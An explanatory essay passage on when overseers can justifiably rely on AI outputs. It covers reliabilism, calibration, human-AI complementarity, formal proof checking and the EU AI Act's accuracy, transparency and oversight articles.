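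Durán also worries that Humphreys demands near-certainty. We can reconcile the two by separating justified belief from the decision to act on it. Suppose a system is right 999 times in 1,000 and each right answer gains one unit. If an error loses 10 units, relying on the system gains 0.989 units per case on average. If an error loses 5,000 units, relying on the system loses about 4 units per case. The user's 99.9% confidence in each answer is equally justified in both situations, but the user should act on it without a further check only in the first.

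### Justified for whom?

Schmidt and Blatt would make reliability itself depend on the stakes. They draw on pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect whether someone knows something. Suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you put off depositing a cheque on Friday. If a mistake would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, they may say you don't know until you have checked the hours. Philosophers dispute this view, but an overseer doesn't need to accept it, because the calculation above also supports more checking when errors would do more harm.

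A more important objection to computational reliabilism is that it leaves out the person using the system. For example, a rescue robot might label an object in its camera view "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same label can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another, so tests have to include the people who will read the output.

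An overseer also needs reasons to think that the whole process is reliable. Few users can find these reasons alone, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test the system together with its users. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. On this account, certifiers need some transparency to know what kinds of error to look for, even though computational reliabilism was supposed to make transparency unnecessary.

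An overseer needs such reasons because they have to catch the system's mistakes and be able to tell others why relying on it was reasonable. A reliabilist can fairly reply that knowledge in general doesn't require such reasons, since small children know many things without them, but a child has no duty to check anything. The overseer's reasons can be modest, such as a certificate from a body whose methods are open to public criticism.

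### When the human adds something

People often assume that a human and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. Researchers call this better joint performance complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which Durán co-wrote, proposes counting a record of complementarity as one more indicator of reliability. If a doctor and a system have done better together in the past than either did alone, that is evidence that they are a reliable team.

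Whether a human-AI team does better than either member alone (complementarity) depends partly on how informative the system's confidence is. In the Treaty of Tordesillas example, the model got 784 of 800 firmly recalled dates right and 116 of 200 weakly recalled ones. Suppose a historian would get 80% of either kind right. If the model's confidence is 98% for the first kind and 58% for the second, the historian can take over the 200 weakly recalled dates, and the team gets 784 + 160 = 944 right, compared with 900 for the model alone and 800 for the historian alone. If the model's confidence is 90% for every date, it is still calibrated, but the historian can't tell which dates to take over.

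Real teams often fail to achieve this. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies. On average, teams of a human and an AI system did no better than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams did significantly worse at prediction tasks but better at creative ones. Showing people the system's confidence did not reliably help.

Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because no team can beat a system that is never wrong. It isn't sufficient either, because a team can outperform both of its members and still be wrong too often. If the human is wrong in 45% of cases, the system in 40% and the team in 38%, the team has achieved complementarity but nobody should rely on it. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some group of patients, or require so much of the doctor's time that it isn't worth having. Measuring complementarity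 requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to overrule the system today. It seems most useful for deciding whether human review is worthwhile.

### Approving a system for many similar cases

Suppose a hospital wants software to look for fractures in thousands of wrist X-rays a year, and later examinations show whether the software was right. The manager should mainly check its calibration and refinement on a sample of the hospital's own patients, and within important groups of them. The manager doesn't need the reasons behind each reading, because errors will show up in the record and the hospital can correct or withdraw the software.

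The sample has to be large if errors would be serious. To be 95% sure that a system makes a particular error less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without that error, because a system with an error rate of one in 1,000 would get through that many without an error only about 5% of the time. Testers also can't rely on a system's record elsewhere. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark. That disagreement is a good reason to test the system again before using it in those countries, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

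Even with plenty of data, the manager has to know what the confidence is about. Durán describes a model that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the data reflected differences in the care patients had received. If asthma patients did well because doctors treated them more intensively, a hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would remove the treatment that had kept their risk low. A calibration test on past patients could not reveal this problem, but an expert who saw that asthma lowered the score would probably ask why.

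### Accepting one high-stakes answer

Suppose a police officer sends the rescue robot into a suspected bomb laboratory, and the robot's radiation map shows no danger. The map has been right in 99% of rooms. Should the officer go in?

The record isn't enough, because the officer also needs to know whether this room is like the others. According to Schmidt and Blatt, the robot's map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. That possibility is a defeater for the 99%. The officer has to ask what the reading is based on, whether anything about this room undermines it, and whether the system took that into account when it set its confidence. These questions concern whether one particular confidence is justified, which can't be determined from calibration or average reliability.

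A second check helps if it can fail in different ways from the first. If a hazard map misses one hazard in 100, a handheld meter misses one in 50, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 5,000. But if neither can detect contaminated liquid, the meter adds nothing in a room where that liquid is the danger.

When a language model gives reasons for its answer, the overseer can't assume that those reasons produced its confidence, but can often check them directly. If Tom chose the gardener as his suspect by tossing a coin, but the evidence in his report held up, his boss would still have good reasons to suspect the gardener. For a single important answer, asking for reasons that someone else can check is therefore more useful than asking only for a confidence number.

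### Judging a new kind of work

BenevolentAI had no track record with COVID-19 treatments when it identified baricitinib, because the disease was new. Its success with other diseases was some evidence, but it was unclear how far that success would carry over. Other scientists could, however, assess the proposed mechanism, and some objected that baricitinib might also weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. The team that had used BenevolentAI largely accepted this concern for patients with weak immune systems, and research on the drug continued.

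An overseer in this position should rely more on the content of the work than on the system's confidence in it. Splitting the work into familiar steps can help because some steps may have their own track record, but steps that are each correct may still not fit together. Responsiveness tests can show whether the system's confidence falls when someone removes a key piece of evidence, but they can't show that the level of confidence is right. Small, reversible trials are the best way to build a track record. If nobody can check the reasons and a trial would be too dangerous, the overseer has no good basis for relying on the work, however confident the system is.

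### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can verify a proof without trusting its author or reading every line. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone states the theorem in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.

Suppose only one in ten of a model's proofs is correct, and the proof checker's kernel wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. Out of 10 million attempts, the kernel will accept the million good proofs and about 9 of the 9 million bad ones. An accepted proof is therefore almost certainly correct, even though most of the model's proofs are wrong. This is true whether the model's stated confidence was 50% or 99%.

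The overseer still relies on the kernel and the computer that runs it. A kernel is much easier to trust than a language model because it is short enough for experts to inspect and does the same narrow job for every author. But its error rate depends on which proofs it is given, because a system that makes ordinary mistakes is unlikely to trigger a flaw in the kernel, while one that tries millions of variations until something passes might find one. Running the proof through a second, separately written checker reduces this risk. The overseer should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

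The larger risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone accidentally writes "every even prime greater than 2". There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true and the kernel will accept a very short proof. If 2% of formal statements contain a mistake like this, 2% of the proofs the overseer receives will be of the wrong theorem, even if the kernel is perfect.

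A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a theorem's statement is the right one, so a person who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though not the whole proof. Simple tests help, such as asking for an example of a number that meets the theorem's conditions, but confidence that the statement is the right one still rests on that person's judgement.

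Formal verification can prove that a program meets a written specification. Durán says it would have caught the Ariane 5 error, but that depends on the specification. A proof that the software could handle every velocity Ariane 4 might reach would have been correct, but it would not have caught the error. Many other questions, such as whether a patient has cancer, can't be settled by formal proof because the answers depend on facts about the world.

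### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some used in biometrics and some built into regulated products. Three of its articles directly concern what overseers can check.

The accuracy requirement is mostly reliabilist. Under *Article 15*, systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that developers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. But a system could meet a 90% accuracy target while stating 99% confidence in every answer.

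The transparency requirement is weaker than the transparency view. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the organisation using a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable". An opaque system could therefore apparently comply if its developer tested it well and described its limits. The requirement is close to what Schmidt and Blatt recommend, because it gives users reasons to trust or distrust a system without showing how it reached each answer.

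According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in areas such as policing or border control. The second check is most useful if it draws on different evidence, because two people who look at the same blurred image may make the same mistake.

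These rules suit the fracture software best. They would also help the police officer, who would have to be told about the map's known limits. But they don't require a system to give checkable reasons for an individual answer, and they help little with a new kind of task, because the declared accuracy comes from tests for the system's intended purpose. Articles 13 and 14 don't mention calibration or require anyone to check whether a system's confidence responds to evidence.

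None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU made the amendments partly because technical standards for compliance were late. The people writing those standards could still add tests of calibration to the accuracy metrics, and of whether confidence falls when key evidence is missing.
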